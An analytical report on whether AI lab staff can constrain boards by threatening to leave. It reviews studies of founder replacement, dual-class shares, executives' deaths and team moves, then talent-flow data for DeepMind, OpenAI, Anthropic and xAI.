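Ewens and Marx mention the risk that employees loyal to the founder will leave, but they didn't count resignations. Their estimate of the effect of replacing a founder still includes any harm those resignations caused. The average effect could hardly have been positive if replacing a founder usually led to ruinous mass resignations.

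Two things limit what a lab's board can learn from this. Looser non-compete laws also help a start-up hire engineers, and make it easier for its own engineers to leave, so some of the benefit may not come from the new executive. More importantly, the estimate applies mainly to founders whom investors replaced because a good successor had become available. Investors who feared a walkout may have kept the founder regardless of the law, and those companies are the most like OpenAI in 2023.

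The results of replacing a founder also vary widely. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish start-ups and argued that the best and worst performers are the most likely to replace their founders. Start-ups that replaced their founders were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

A researcher who sees only the survivors could therefore misjudge the effect of replacing founders. Suppose 100 companies worth $10 million each replace their founders. Forty fail and the other 60 grow to $15 million, for an overall average of $9 million. Another 100 such companies keep their founders. Ten fail and 90 grow to $11 million, for an overall average of $9.9 million. Replacement looks better among the survivors, although it did worse overall. Wasserman's surveys could have this problem because only surviving companies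 could answer them.

Losing other senior people seems harmful. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, studied young British companies, using a local business-support policy that gave some managers better opportunities elsewhere. Companies performed significantly worse after senior managers left, which Wang attributes to the difficulty of replacing them. This is compatible with Ewens and Marx's result, because investors who replace a founder choose the moment and can have a successor ready, whereas a company whose managers resign has to look for replacements afterwards. A board could therefore be right that it needs a new chief executive and still leave the company worse off by making the change, if enough senior managers go too.

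### Extra votes in listed companies

A founder who controls enough votes, as Musk does at SpaceX, depends less on staff loyalty. Dual-class shares carry different numbers of votes. According to Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, 10% of the American companies that went public between 1980 and 2025 had them. In 2025 alone, the figure was 41% (37 of 90 companies), including 15 of the 31 technology companies. Anthropic's October 2026 filing continues the trend toward dual-class shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

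*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), which excludes some types of company, puts the 2025 figure at about 35%. It also finds that a founder was chief executive at 47% of dual-class companies when they went public, compared with 38% of other companies. Nearly all of this difference came from companies that went public after 2012.

Ritter found that, over their first three years on the stock market, dual-class technology companies returned on average about 19 percentage points more than established companies of similar size and valuation. Other newly listed technology companies returned about 2 points less than comparable established companies. Outside technology, newly listed companies lagged by 12 to 14 points, whether or not they had dual-class shares.

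Dual-class technology companies may have done well for reasons other than their founders' extra votes. Founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on keeping control, so investors may be accepting dual-class shares to get into companies that would have done well anyway. There were also only 309 of these companies in 45 years, so a few enormous successes could have raised the average a lot.

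Any advantage seems to fade as companies age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) found that dual-class companies started with higher valuations than other companies but gradually lost their lead. According to Adams and Ferreira's summary of the published version, the study matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. At the end of the year they went public, the dual-class companies had a market value of 3.20 times their assets, compared with 2.81 for the others. From the seventh year, their valuations were lower than the others'. Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early advantage, and the later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits had widened.

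Escalon, a business-services company, describes research that found a similar pattern for founder chief executives in general. The value they added fell to almost nothing nearly three years after the company went public, and then turned negative. This second-hand summary adds little weight, but it agrees with Wasserman's finding that founder control does more harm as a company ages. If the pattern is real, founders are most likely to be worth protecting in the early years, but the extra votes they get from dual-class shares usually last much longer. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies that Cremers and colleagues studied had given up that share structure within nine years of going public.

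Other studies reached different answers partly because they looked at different companies. Adams and Ferreira review research on the 1990s, which found that dual-class companies were valued lower than others from the day they went public and replaced their chief executives slightly less often. Many of those companies were family businesses, media groups or former divisions of larger companies. Recent dual-class companies are mostly technology companies led by their founders. Adams and Ferreira conclude that researchers still don't know whether extra votes raise or lower a company's value.

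Extra votes may not keep founders in office for longer. Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer than others. Among companies that went public with a founder as chief executive and were still listed seven years later, the founder was still in charge at 75% of dual-class companies and 67% of the others, but this comparison leaves out companies that failed or were acquired. When Adams and Ferreira counted every founder who was chief executive at the listing, including those still in office at the end of the data, the average time in the job since going public was 4.1 years at dual-class companies and 5.0 years at the others. Some of that gap arises because dual-class listings are more recent, so their founders have had less time to serve.

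One explanation is that extra votes can make a company easier to sell. To control an ordinary company, a buyer may need to buy a large block of shares from the founder, who knows more about the company's prospects and can hold out for a high price. If a small number of special shares carries control, the two sides have less to negotiate. Founders can also leave because they are tired or rich enough, or because investors and staff have lost confidence in them. The figures on time in office don't separate these reasons, so they don't show how many founders with a majority of the votes left because their staff had turned against them.

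## Studies of sudden deaths, absences and team moves

A threat to leave gives staff power over a board only if losing them would hurt the company. Ordinary departures are a poor measure of that harm because they are more common at companies already in trouble.

Deaths and serious illnesses get around much of this problem. A founder's heart attack has little to do with how the company is doing, so researchers can treat its timing as roughly random. They find similar companies that didn't lose anyone and compare how much each group changed. Suppose sales fall from 100 to 70 at companies that lost a founder, while they rise from 100 to 110 at the others. The estimated effect of the death is

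$$(70-100)-(110-100)=-40$$

Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected both groups, such as growth across the industry. The results would be misleading if founders became ill because their companies were struggling, so researchers also check that the two groups were on similar trends before the death.

### Founders and chief executives

*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) studied 16,127 Norwegian companies, each founded between 1999 and 2007 by a majority owner. By the end of 2010, 205 of these owners had died. Becker and Hvide paired each of the 205 companies with a similar one that had started in the same year and whose owner was still alive. The deaths cut the companies' survival by about 25% and doubled their risk of bankruptcy. Over four years, sales fell by 60% on average and employment by 17%, according to VoxEU's *Do entrepreneurs matter?*. Becker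 and Hvide found no recovery even after four or five years, though they had expected one to follow an initial dip.

Any sudden change of leader might do this kind of damage, so the researchers also compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their company with the deaths of those who hadn't. Founders' deaths did much more harm, which suggests the companies had lost something particular to the founder.

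Most of these companies were tiny, though. The effects were strong among companies with five to eight employees, but Becker and Hvide found no effect in the largest fifth, possibly because those companies varied so much. Effects were also weaker in companies more than seven years old.

A bigger study by the same researchers gives less reason to think that companies soon stop depending on their founders. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022) covers nearly 1,500 deaths and finds that sales at larger start-ups fell by about 60% on average. "Larger" is relative, since most new Norwegian companies have only a handful of employees. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* explains that the study drew on 73,000 companies and counted the death of anyone who had owned at least 10% of a company at the start. Start-ups more than eight years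 old also suffered a large and lasting fall in sales. The harm was smaller where the founder had invested in the company but didn't work there.

Illness allows a closer comparison, because the same chief executive is present in some years and partly absent in others. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon used hospital records for the chief executives of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. In an early version cited by Becker and Hvide, a chief executive spending more than 30 days in hospital within a year lowered the company's return on assets by about 1 percentage point, or $100,000 for a company with $10 million of assets. In the published version, *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), the effects were larger at growing companies and in industries that rely heavily on skilled people, and both descriptions fit frontier labs. Hospital stays by other senior executives didn't hurt performance in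 the same way.

A chief executive's stay in hospital could do more or less damage than a dismissal. It is worse than a planned replacement because the company can't appoint a successor during the illness. But staff expect the chief executive to come back, so they have little reason to leave.

The evidence on founders of listed companies is quite different. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study of 53 deaths of senior managers at American listed companies, in which share prices usually fell after a chief executive died but rose if the chief executive was also the founder. Later research confirmed this. Those founders may have stayed too long. Shleifer and Vishny's explanation also fits, because a death frees the company from a founder without staff following the founder to a competitor. In either case, the Norwegian results are a poor guide to what a large lab would lose if its founder died.

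### Early hires

A board may depend on a founder's first recruits as well as on the founder. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) compared about 25,000 American start-ups that lost a member of their initial team to a premature death with closely matched start-ups that didn't. For most companies, the study defined the founders as the three best-paid people present from the start. It called everyone else employed in the first year an "early joiner".

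Losing one early joiner lowered both a company's employment and its revenue by about 6%, and the gap was still there ten years later. Companies that lost someone hired in the second year recovered within two to three years. Choi and colleagues think early joiners are harder to replace because the first staff develop routines and unwritten knowledge together that a replacement can't easily learn.

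This is the best evidence that early hires can be hard to replace even if they aren't famous or senior. But it comes from companies where one person was a noticeable part of the workforce. Choi and colleagues followed companies for only ten years after founding, and found that early joiners mattered relatively more in small teams. At a lab with thousands of employees, the death of one early hire would surely reduce revenue by much less than 6%, unless that person ran something nobody else understood.

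### Collaborators of scientists and inventors

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly and 5,267 people who had written papers with them. They matched nearly all of these collaborators with scientists of similar career age and output whose own star co-author was still alive. After a star's death, the collaborators' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover.

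The fall took three to four years to become statistically significant. Collaborators who worked on topics similar to the star's lost more, but those who had worked with the star most often or most recently did not lose significantly more. The researchers found no sign that the star's connections to funding bodies explained the loss. They concluded that collaborators had mainly lost a source of ideas.

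Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied inventors, many of whom worked for companies. They matched each of 4,714 American inventors who had died at 60 or younger with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared 14,150 co-inventors of the dead with 13,350 co-inventors of the living. Eight years after the deaths, the co-inventors of the dead earned 4% less (about $7,000 a year), and their patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, was 15% lower.

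Jaravel and colleagues also looked at inventors who had worked for the same employer as the dead inventor but never shared a patent with them. These coworkers went on to produce slightly more patents, perhaps because the death opened up promotions and resources. The decline was therefore specific to people who had worked with the inventor, and it was larger for those who had done more of their work together. Most of it came from joint projects that could no longer happen. The survivors' total patents fell by about 9%, but by only about 3% when patents shared with the dead inventor are excluded.

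The value of a partnership also seemed to grow as the partners learned to work together. This gives researchers a reason to move as a group even if none of them is loyal to a leader, because one person leaving alone ends the partnership for everyone, while a group that leaves together takes it from their employer. A 4% difference in earnings would hardly sway someone with millions of dollars in shares, but a researcher who cares about the work might mind losing 15% of their output.

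Jaravel and colleagues' study is probably the most relevant of these studies to a lab, because it covers technical staff at companies of many sizes. Its percentages are less useful, since patent teams usually have two or three members, while training a frontier model can involve hundreds of people who share the same code and computers.

### Newcomers after a star's death

A research field may do better after losing a star even if the star's collaborators do worse. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 small research fields that had lost one of 452 stars with 31,142 similar fields that hadn't. After the deaths, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected fields, and everyone else published 8.6% more.

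Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers to begin with, so the two changes together imply a rise of about 5%:

$$0.11\times(-20.7\%)+0.89\times 8.6\%\approx 5.4\%$$

The direct estimate was 5.2%, but it was too imprecise to rule out no change. Most of the new activity came from outsiders to the field, who drew on different earlier research and whose papers were especially likely to become highly cited. The researchers think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators were close-knit or had influence over grants and journals.

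A lab might also benefit from new ideas if a dominant leader left, but this study doesn't show that, because the newcomers in it joined a field rather than an employer. If a lab's researchers leave and competitors take up their work, AI research may do just as well while the lab does worse. A board whose mission is about how AI develops in the world might accept that more easily than the lab's shareholders would. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin also warn against applying their results to "big science", where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the work. Frontier AI is much closer to that than to the small biomedical laboratories they studied.

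### Moving alone or with colleagues

A company's loss also depends on what its former staff can do elsewhere. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) followed star analysts who assessed shares for investors at investment banks. On average, analysts' performance dropped immediately after they changed employers and stayed lower for at least five years. It fell most among those who moved alone or to a weaker firm. Analysts who moved to a similar firm did worse for two years, and those who took colleagues with them or joined a better firm showed no significant decline.

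Some of a star's success therefore seems to come from the employer. Groysberg (2011) went further in a column for managers, writing that "it is often the organization that makes the individual successful". Investors may have agreed, since share prices did especially badly when a firm hired a star from a better firm.

The analysts chose whether to move and with whom, so their moves are weaker evidence of cause than sudden deaths are. A bank that wants someone badly enough to hire their colleagues too may have picked an analyst who would have done well anyway. Bankruptcy removes part of this problem because it forces people to look for work. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that American inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after a bankruptcy. Inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new employer, and those who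 did became more productive. But they chose to stay together, and the best teams may have been the most eager to do so.

One famous researcher's resignation may be less alarming for a lab's board than it looks, because the researcher leaves behind the colleagues and computers that made the work possible. A group that can move together to an equally well-equipped company is a more serious threat, and Microsoft offered OpenAI's staff such a move in November 2023. A start-up with little computing power would have been more like one of the weaker firms in the analyst study, even if the whole team had gone there.

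### Managers who leave after the chief executive

Most boards change their chief executive without losing the whole management team. *Co-Worker Complementarity and the Stability of Top Management Teams* (Hayes, Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) examined 8,122 company-years at listed American companies between 1994 and 2000. In an average year, 13.8% of top managers below the chief executive left. This rose to 17.7% in years when the chief executive changed, and to 24.4% when the new one had been at the company for less than five years. At these rates, a team of four would lose about one manager in the year a relative newcomer took over, compared with about one every two years normally.

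Paul Oyer of Stanford GSB (2004) reports a similar contrast. A top manager had a nearly 15% chance of leaving when the successor came from inside the company, and 30% when the successor came from outside. By these figures, OpenAI's directors chose the riskier kind of successor when they replaced Murati with Shear.

Hayes and colleagues argue that managers and chief executives become more productive as they get used to each other, so a manager is worth less to the company once the chief executive has gone. In support, they found that long-serving managers were especially likely to leave when a long-serving chief executive did. Loyalty could also explain this pattern, and the researchers note that part of the value of working together might come from working with friends.

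The figures don't separate managers who quit in protest from those who retired or were dismissed by the new chief executive, because Hayes and colleagues recorded only that a manager was no longer on the company's list of executive officers. Boards sometimes remove several managers after poor results, and candidates who fail to get the top job may leave too. The researchers argue that these explanations can't account for the whole pattern, but the 24.4% is an upper limit on how many managers followed their old boss out by choice.

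### From one departure to a walkout

A board can't use any of these averages to estimate what the company would lose if many people resigned at once. After a single death, colleagues can take over the work and the company can hire a replacement. Suppose six engineers know how to keep a training run going and the company needs any two of them. Losing one would have almost no effect, so a study of single deaths would suggest that none of the six matters much, even though the run would stop if five left together.

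Adding up single losses can also overstate the total. If five specialists each do an essential part of a project, losing any one of them might reduce the project's value by 80% until a replacement arrives. Adding the five losses gives 400%, but the company can't lose more than the whole project. Choi and colleagues' figure of 6% for each early joiner has a similar problem. Ten such losses in a row would leave a company at 54% of its size ($0.94^{10}$), but ten people leaving on the same day could do far more damage, or far less if they all did the same job.

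Jaravel and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that coworkers might depend heavily on one another's work and still be unharmed by a death because the employer could replace the person who died. A lab that lost several hundred researchers in a week would struggle to replace them, especially if no one else had the right experience.

The closest historical parallel in this literature is the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists from German universities. Fabian Waldinger, cited by Jaravel and colleagues, found that losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. He found no wider harm to other scientists at the same university. That is mildly encouraging for an employer, but a university department can continue as a set of separate projects, while a lab training one large model may not be able to.

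Walkouts also differ from sudden deaths in who leaves. Death is more or less unrelated to talent, but the first employees to resign are likely to be those with the best offers, and they may join a direct competitor. Their departure can make it riskier for others to stay, as in the earlier example of 100 employees. But a company can bargain with people who resign and sometimes get them back. Studies of sudden deaths can't measure these effects, so they could understate or overstate the damage from a walkout.

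### Real and feared dependence

Directors base their decisions on what they think they would lose, which they can overestimate or underestimate. They are likely to overrate a well-known leader if they credit that person with work that depended on the company's staff and equipment. Ewens and Marx found that start-ups often benefited when investors replaced a founder, which suggests that some boards wait too long. Studies of deaths could easily miss this benefit because they include good and bad founders alike.

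Some evidence suggests that shareholders can tell which chief executives matter. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) found that share price reactions to chief executives' deaths predicted how the companies' operating performance would change. The deaths of old chief executives tended to raise the share price, and the researchers concluded that many chief executives reduce their company's value.

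Directors may also underrate less prominent staff, such as an early hire without a senior title or a pair of researchers who work unusually well together. Because the harm from departures can take time to appear, a board that saw no fall in output six months after a group of scientists left might wrongly conclude that it had never needed them. The delay could be shorter in AI, since Jaravel and colleagues found that losses emerged more gradually in fields where inventions take longer.

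Fear that a company can't cope without a key person can itself harm the company. Mauricio Medeiros Junior, an economist who studied Brazilian start-ups, found that losing a founder reduced their credit by 63%, mainly when the founder had also been a manager. The lenders may have judged the companies correctly, but a company that needs outside money, as a frontier lab does, suffers when it loses credit even if its remaining staff could have coped. If investors believe a lab can't survive without its chief executive, its directors have to take that belief seriously even if they don't share it.

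Directors can learn a little by looking at which decisions stalled when someone was ill or on leave. To prepare for losing a whole team, they would have to work out in advance who else could do each job, how long it would take to hire replacements, and whether another company has the computers and money to take everyone.

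## Data on who moves between labs

Staff can only credibly threaten to leave if someone else will hire them. Counts of people moving between labs suggest that many AI researchers could find another job, but the counts don't reliably show whether any of them would leave to support a leader.

Two firms produce most of these counts, and both work from public information rather than the labs' personnel records. Zeki Data, a British company, used 30,000 open-access sources for its 2025 report on AI workers, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*. SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, uses LinkedIn profiles.

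### Arrivals and departures

Zeki's newest analysis covers 20,900 people at ten companies and uses data it compiled in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, explains that Zeki counted research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", but left out managers, executives, interns and people in customer-facing or non-technical jobs. Zeki may have undercounted because not everyone's job is public.

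Zeki's main measure is the number of people who join a lab for each one who leaves. At Google DeepMind, this fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows the latest ratios alongside Zeki's growth figures and the two-year retention rates SignalFire (2025) published in May 2025.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Hires still there after two years |
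|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | No figure | 64% (whole company) |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |

A high ratio looks like a sign that people want to stay, but a lab can get one just by growing fast. If a share $l$ of the staff leaves in a year and headcount grows by $g$, the lab must hire enough people to replace the leavers and to grow, so the ratio is

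$$R = \frac{g+l}{l} = 1 + \frac{g}{l}$$

Faster growth raises a lab's ratio of hires to departures even if its staff are no more likely to stay. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 staff and lose 100 of them. If the first grows by 27%, as DeepMind has on average, it hires 370 people and has a ratio of 3.7. If the second grows by 152%, like Anthropic, it hires 1,620 people and has a ratio of 16.2.

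Slower hiring could explain the whole fall in DeepMind's ratio. If 5% of its staff left every year, a ratio of 12 would mean 55% growth and a ratio of 2 would mean 5% growth. Google also merged its Brain research team into DeepMind in the second quarter of 2023. If Zeki counted those people as arrivals, the starting figure was too high.

Applying the same formula to each company's ratio and growth rate suggests that roughly 7% of Anthropic's research and engineering staff left in a year, compared with roughly 21% of OpenAI's. These estimates could be far off because they combine growth rates averaged over several years with ratios for 2025. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Anthropic lost a smaller share of its staff.

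That doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic's staff are more loyal. In the example of the lab that grows by 152%, nearly two-thirds of the staff at the end of the year had joined that year. Few people leave a job they have just started, so a lab with many new staff should lose fewer people for a while, whoever runs it.

### Where people went

Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic's lead could reflect its appeal or the number of jobs it had to fill. To tell which, Zeki would need to compare these shares with each company's share of all hiring. If Anthropic did a quarter of the hiring, it would attract a quarter of the leavers without being especially popular.

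The spread of destinations and the timing are both some evidence that staff did not leave en masse to follow one leader. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day control only in August 2026, so almost all of the fall in the ratio happened while he was in charge, and his presence didn't keep people from leaving.

Other figures from Zeki sound worse for DeepMind than they are. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all research and engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. A 2.6-fold rise in hiring across the region would produce that fall even if DeepMind hired the same number of people in both periods. Nolan also reports a "net loss" in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, because specialists in them made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. If two people joined for each one who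 left, about 31 of these specialists arrived for every 19 who left, so their number was probably still rising, though the newcomers may have been less experienced.

### SignalFire's earlier picture

SignalFire's retention rates cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so they leave out more recent hires. They measure how many were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic's 80% retention over two years means that about 11% leave each year, and OpenAI's 67% means about 18%. This roughly agrees with the estimates from Zeki's data, which also show Anthropic losing fewer people than OpenAI.

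The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. In a hypothetical group of 150 hires, chance alone could easily move the rate by five points either way. The Meta figure covers the whole company, not just AI researchers, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, so some of the people who left were laid off.

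Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023, yet about a third of the people it hired between 2021 and early 2023 left within two years. Some left before the letter, but many of the others must have signed it and left not long afterwards, as Sutskever and Murati did.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. If these are ratios of people rather than of probabilities, differences in company size explain part of them. When a company with 5,000 engineers and one with 500 each lose 2% of their engineers to the other, 100 people move one way and 10 the other. SignalFire says some of the imbalance is expected, because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving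 team.

Later figures from SignalFire are hard to reconcile with these. In August 2025 it published ratios of engineers hired to engineers lost: 2.68 at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. They appeared in a Wall Street Journal article that Tech Today's *SignalFire* summarises. Zeki's figure for Anthropic in 2025 is 22. The firms counted different jobs over different periods, but that hardly explains an eightfold gap. If 11% of Anthropic's engineers left each year, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that its engineering staff grew by only 18% a year, far slower than the company was expanding. Zeki's figure therefore seems closer to the truth, unless SignalFire's ratio measures something else.

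Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess because both companies have small headcounts and short histories. SignalFire's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), has no new data on retention at individual labs or on moves between them. It estimates that about 9% of engineers at large technology companies leave each year, but that average covers engineers of every length of service, so it isn't comparable with the labs' rates for new hires.

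SignalFire is an investor with about $3 billion under management. It uses the same database to help the start-ups it backs with hiring, so a striking result about talent is good advertising for that service. It has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, which isn't among the notable investments it lists. Its explanation deserves more caution than its counts, because it credits Anthropic's retention to a culture of autonomy and open debate, and LinkedIn profiles contain no evidence about culture.

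### What pay does

Labs spend heavily to influence where researchers work. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* reports that in summer 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wouldn't match them because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. He added that his employees were staying anyway.

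If he was right, the refusals are better evidence of attachment than a retention rate, because staying meant turning down a large sum. But people can be attached to a mission or to their colleagues rather than to the chief executive. They may also have thought that their Anthropic shares would be worth more than Meta's offer.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra shares worth $20 million or more, to staff who were considering joining Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI's managers evidently believed that valuable staff might follow a departed leader and that money could stop them. The offers are rare evidence of what a company will pay to keep people who are loyal to a former leader, although some of these staff may have been more interested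 in the new company's research than in Sutskever.

DeepMind reportedly has agreements with some researchers that bar them from joining a competitor for six to twelve months, during which it pays their normal salary. These agreements can keep someone out of a rival lab without making them more loyal. They also make the data harder to interpret, because a person who resigned last year may not appear at a new employer until this year.

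Shares that haven't vested are a less visible way of keeping people. Say a researcher joins with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years, and the share price rises fivefold in the first two. The half that hasn't vested is now worth $5 million, and the researcher loses it by leaving. A competitor has to offer $5 million to make up the loss. A retention table shows only that the researcher stayed, not whether the reason was the shares or loyalty to the chief executive.

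Faster vesting weakens this hold. If the same grant vested over two years, the researcher could leave then without losing any shares. A lab that speeds up vesting to attract recruits therefore makes it easier for them to leave, and may need to keep giving them new shares.

Unvested wealth can't fully explain retention. OpenAI's value also rose steeply while SignalFire was tracking these hires, yet OpenAI lost far more of them than Anthropic did.

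The prospect of a stock-market listing also attracts recruits. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, argues that this explains Google's losses more simply than discontent does. Google was already worth more than $4 trillion, so its shares had less room to multiply than those of Anthropic or OpenAI. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), a source says Amodei had expressed concern about recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, some of Anthropic's newer staff are less attached to its founders than the early staff were.

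Anthropic's listing may soon offer a test of why its staff stay. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Before listing, the company had considered unusually long lock-up periods, during which existing shareholders can't sell, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. If resignations jump once staff can sell, some people were probably staying for the money. If they don't, attachment to the company becomes a more plausible explanation, though many people will still have unvested shares to wait for.

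Money doesn't explain all the movement. Several researchers whom Meta recruited at great expense soon left. Axios reports that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to choose their technical approach. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan reasons for leaving that included low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race, and rivals' cash and shares. One former engineer said that people who arrived before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google. That sounds a lot like what happened at the Stanford start-ups, where more people left when a company abandoned its founder's way of working.

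### What public profiles leave out

Public profiles show where people work and when they arrived, but not who recruited them, argued for hiring them or approved the decision. This is the most important gap in the data for testing the idea that chief executives gain power by choosing their staff.

SignalFire (2026) estimates that 9.2% of frontier lab staff work in human resources or recruiting, a higher share than at the big technology companies. At a lab with 4,500 employees, that would be more than 400 people. This suggests that specialists do most of the work of finding and screening candidates, though a chief executive can still approve every hire or personally recruit the most important candidates.

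Profiles are also weak evidence that someone followed a leader. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that a growing number of DeepMind researchers were starting companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". He may well be right, but Zeki's count leaves out managers and executives, so if a research director resigned and took six engineers along, it would show only the engineers' departures.

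Two people can also move between the same companies for unrelated reasons. Nearly half of OpenAI's hires in the past three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. A new recruit will therefore often share a former employer with their boss by coincidence.

Finally, these averages count everyone equally. If a lab has 2,000 researchers and depends heavily on 20 of them, losing half of those 20 raises its annual turnover by only half a percentage point. A board watching the overall rate could miss that loss. Job titles don't help much in identifying key people, since "member of technical staff" can describe a recent graduate or the only person who understands a training system. Published work is a better guide in some cases. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting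 protein structures, had left DeepMind, although it is hard to know how many of the 13 the lab still needed.

### A study that could test for loyalty

A better study would link each hiring decision to what the employee did later. It would record who proposed, interviewed and made the final decision to hire each researcher, along with the researcher's speciality, manager and value of unvested shares. After a senior leader left, it would compare what that leader's recruits did next with what similar colleagues hired by other managers did.

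The calculation would be the same as in the studies of sudden deaths. If the yearly rate of leaving rises from 10% to 28% among the leader's recruits and from 10% to 18% among the others, the recruits' rate has risen by 10 percentage points more (18 minus 8). With only 60 recruits, that is six people, which could easily be chance. The study would need to combine perhaps ten leaders' departures, probably from several labs.

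Even if the data clearly showed that people tend to leave after the leader who hired them does, loyalty might not be the reason. Leaders tend to hire people who share their interests, and those people may leave because the new management has cancelled their project. Comparing researchers within the same project would help. A better comparison would come from a lab where the interview schedule, rather than anyone's preference, determined which manager assessed each candidate. Anyone studying this should also record where people went and what other offers they had, because someone who joins their old boss's new company for twice the pay may have moved for the money.

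To find out whether the most important employees are the ones who follow a departing colleague, managers would have to record who is most important before anyone leaves. After someone resigns, it is too easy to decide that they were never essential or that they were indispensable.

Outside researchers could try a rougher version now, using joint papers and shared former employers in place of hiring records. They would need to check whether a departed leader's former colleagues moved to the leader's new lab more often than other people with the same skills did. They still couldn't see share grants or competing offers.

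The labs already have most of the records needed for the full study, so a board could commission one privately. The directors would have to choose someone independent of the chief executive to run it, since the chief executive has an interest in how large the risk appears. They would also need to distinguish between a leader who resigns on good terms and one the board dismisses, because angry staff might follow a dismissed leader in much greater numbers.

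## Labs that lost founders or whole teams

In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their dismissed chief executive reinstated by threatening to walk out. Other AI labs have since lost founders or large groups of researchers, but in the cases below nobody gained control of a company by leaving it. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, who often rely on anonymous sources. None of these cases involves a board dismissing a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep, so they are weak evidence of whether a board would give way. They are better evidence of whether people can leave together and what a lab loses when they do.

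### xAI

Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders, and all 11 had left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Four left before SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, and the other seven left within eight weeks afterwards. Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning, announced his departure on 10 February, and Jimmy Ba, who co-invented a widely used training method, resigned within a day. The last two to leave were Manuel Kroiss, who led the main stage of model training, and Ross Nordeen, Musk's "right-hand operator".

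Musk's control didn't change. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the two companies as under common control before the merger, and Musk has 85% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. His co-founders could at most weaken the lab by leaving, and a threat to leave would have had little force because no board could overrule Musk.

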